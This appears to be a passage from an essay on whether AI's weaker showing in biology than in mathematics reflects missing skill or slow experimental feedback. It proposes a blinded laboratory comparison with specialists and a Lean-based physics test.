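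The other explanation is that AI may already be as good at biology, but the experiments that would prove it aren't finished. The two explanations overlap because slow experiments also slow training. If a check takes a minute, one computer can do about 500,000 a year, while a laboratory that needs three months per experiment can run four a year, one after another.

Delay in learning outcomes doesn't explain AI's weakness in choosing research directions, because Anthropic's judge already knew how each session had ended. It also doesn't explain why AI is only about level with human forecasters when predictions are scored after the events. But nobody can predict pure chance, so matching the best forecasters might already be close to the limit of what is possible.

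A biology laboratory could distinguish between the explanations by freezing a current model and comparing it with a group of specialists. Each side would make 100 proposals, such as guesses about what particular enzymes do, and staff who didn't know the source of each proposal would test them all. If 30 of the model's proposals worked and only 10 of the specialists' did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the model would have had the skill before experiments showed it. If the model did no better than the specialists, the wait for experimental results could not explain why biology lags behind mathematics.

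Physics could test whether models' skill depends on having their answers checked automatically. Von Hippel points out that many disputes about quantum gravity concern whether a theory is mathematically consistent, and that AI might settle some of them by proof if physicists agreed on the axioms. If models improved sharply at those questions soon after physicists wrote the axioms in Lean, but not at comparable questions without axioms, that would be strong evidence that skill depends on automatic checking, because no new experiment would have taken place.
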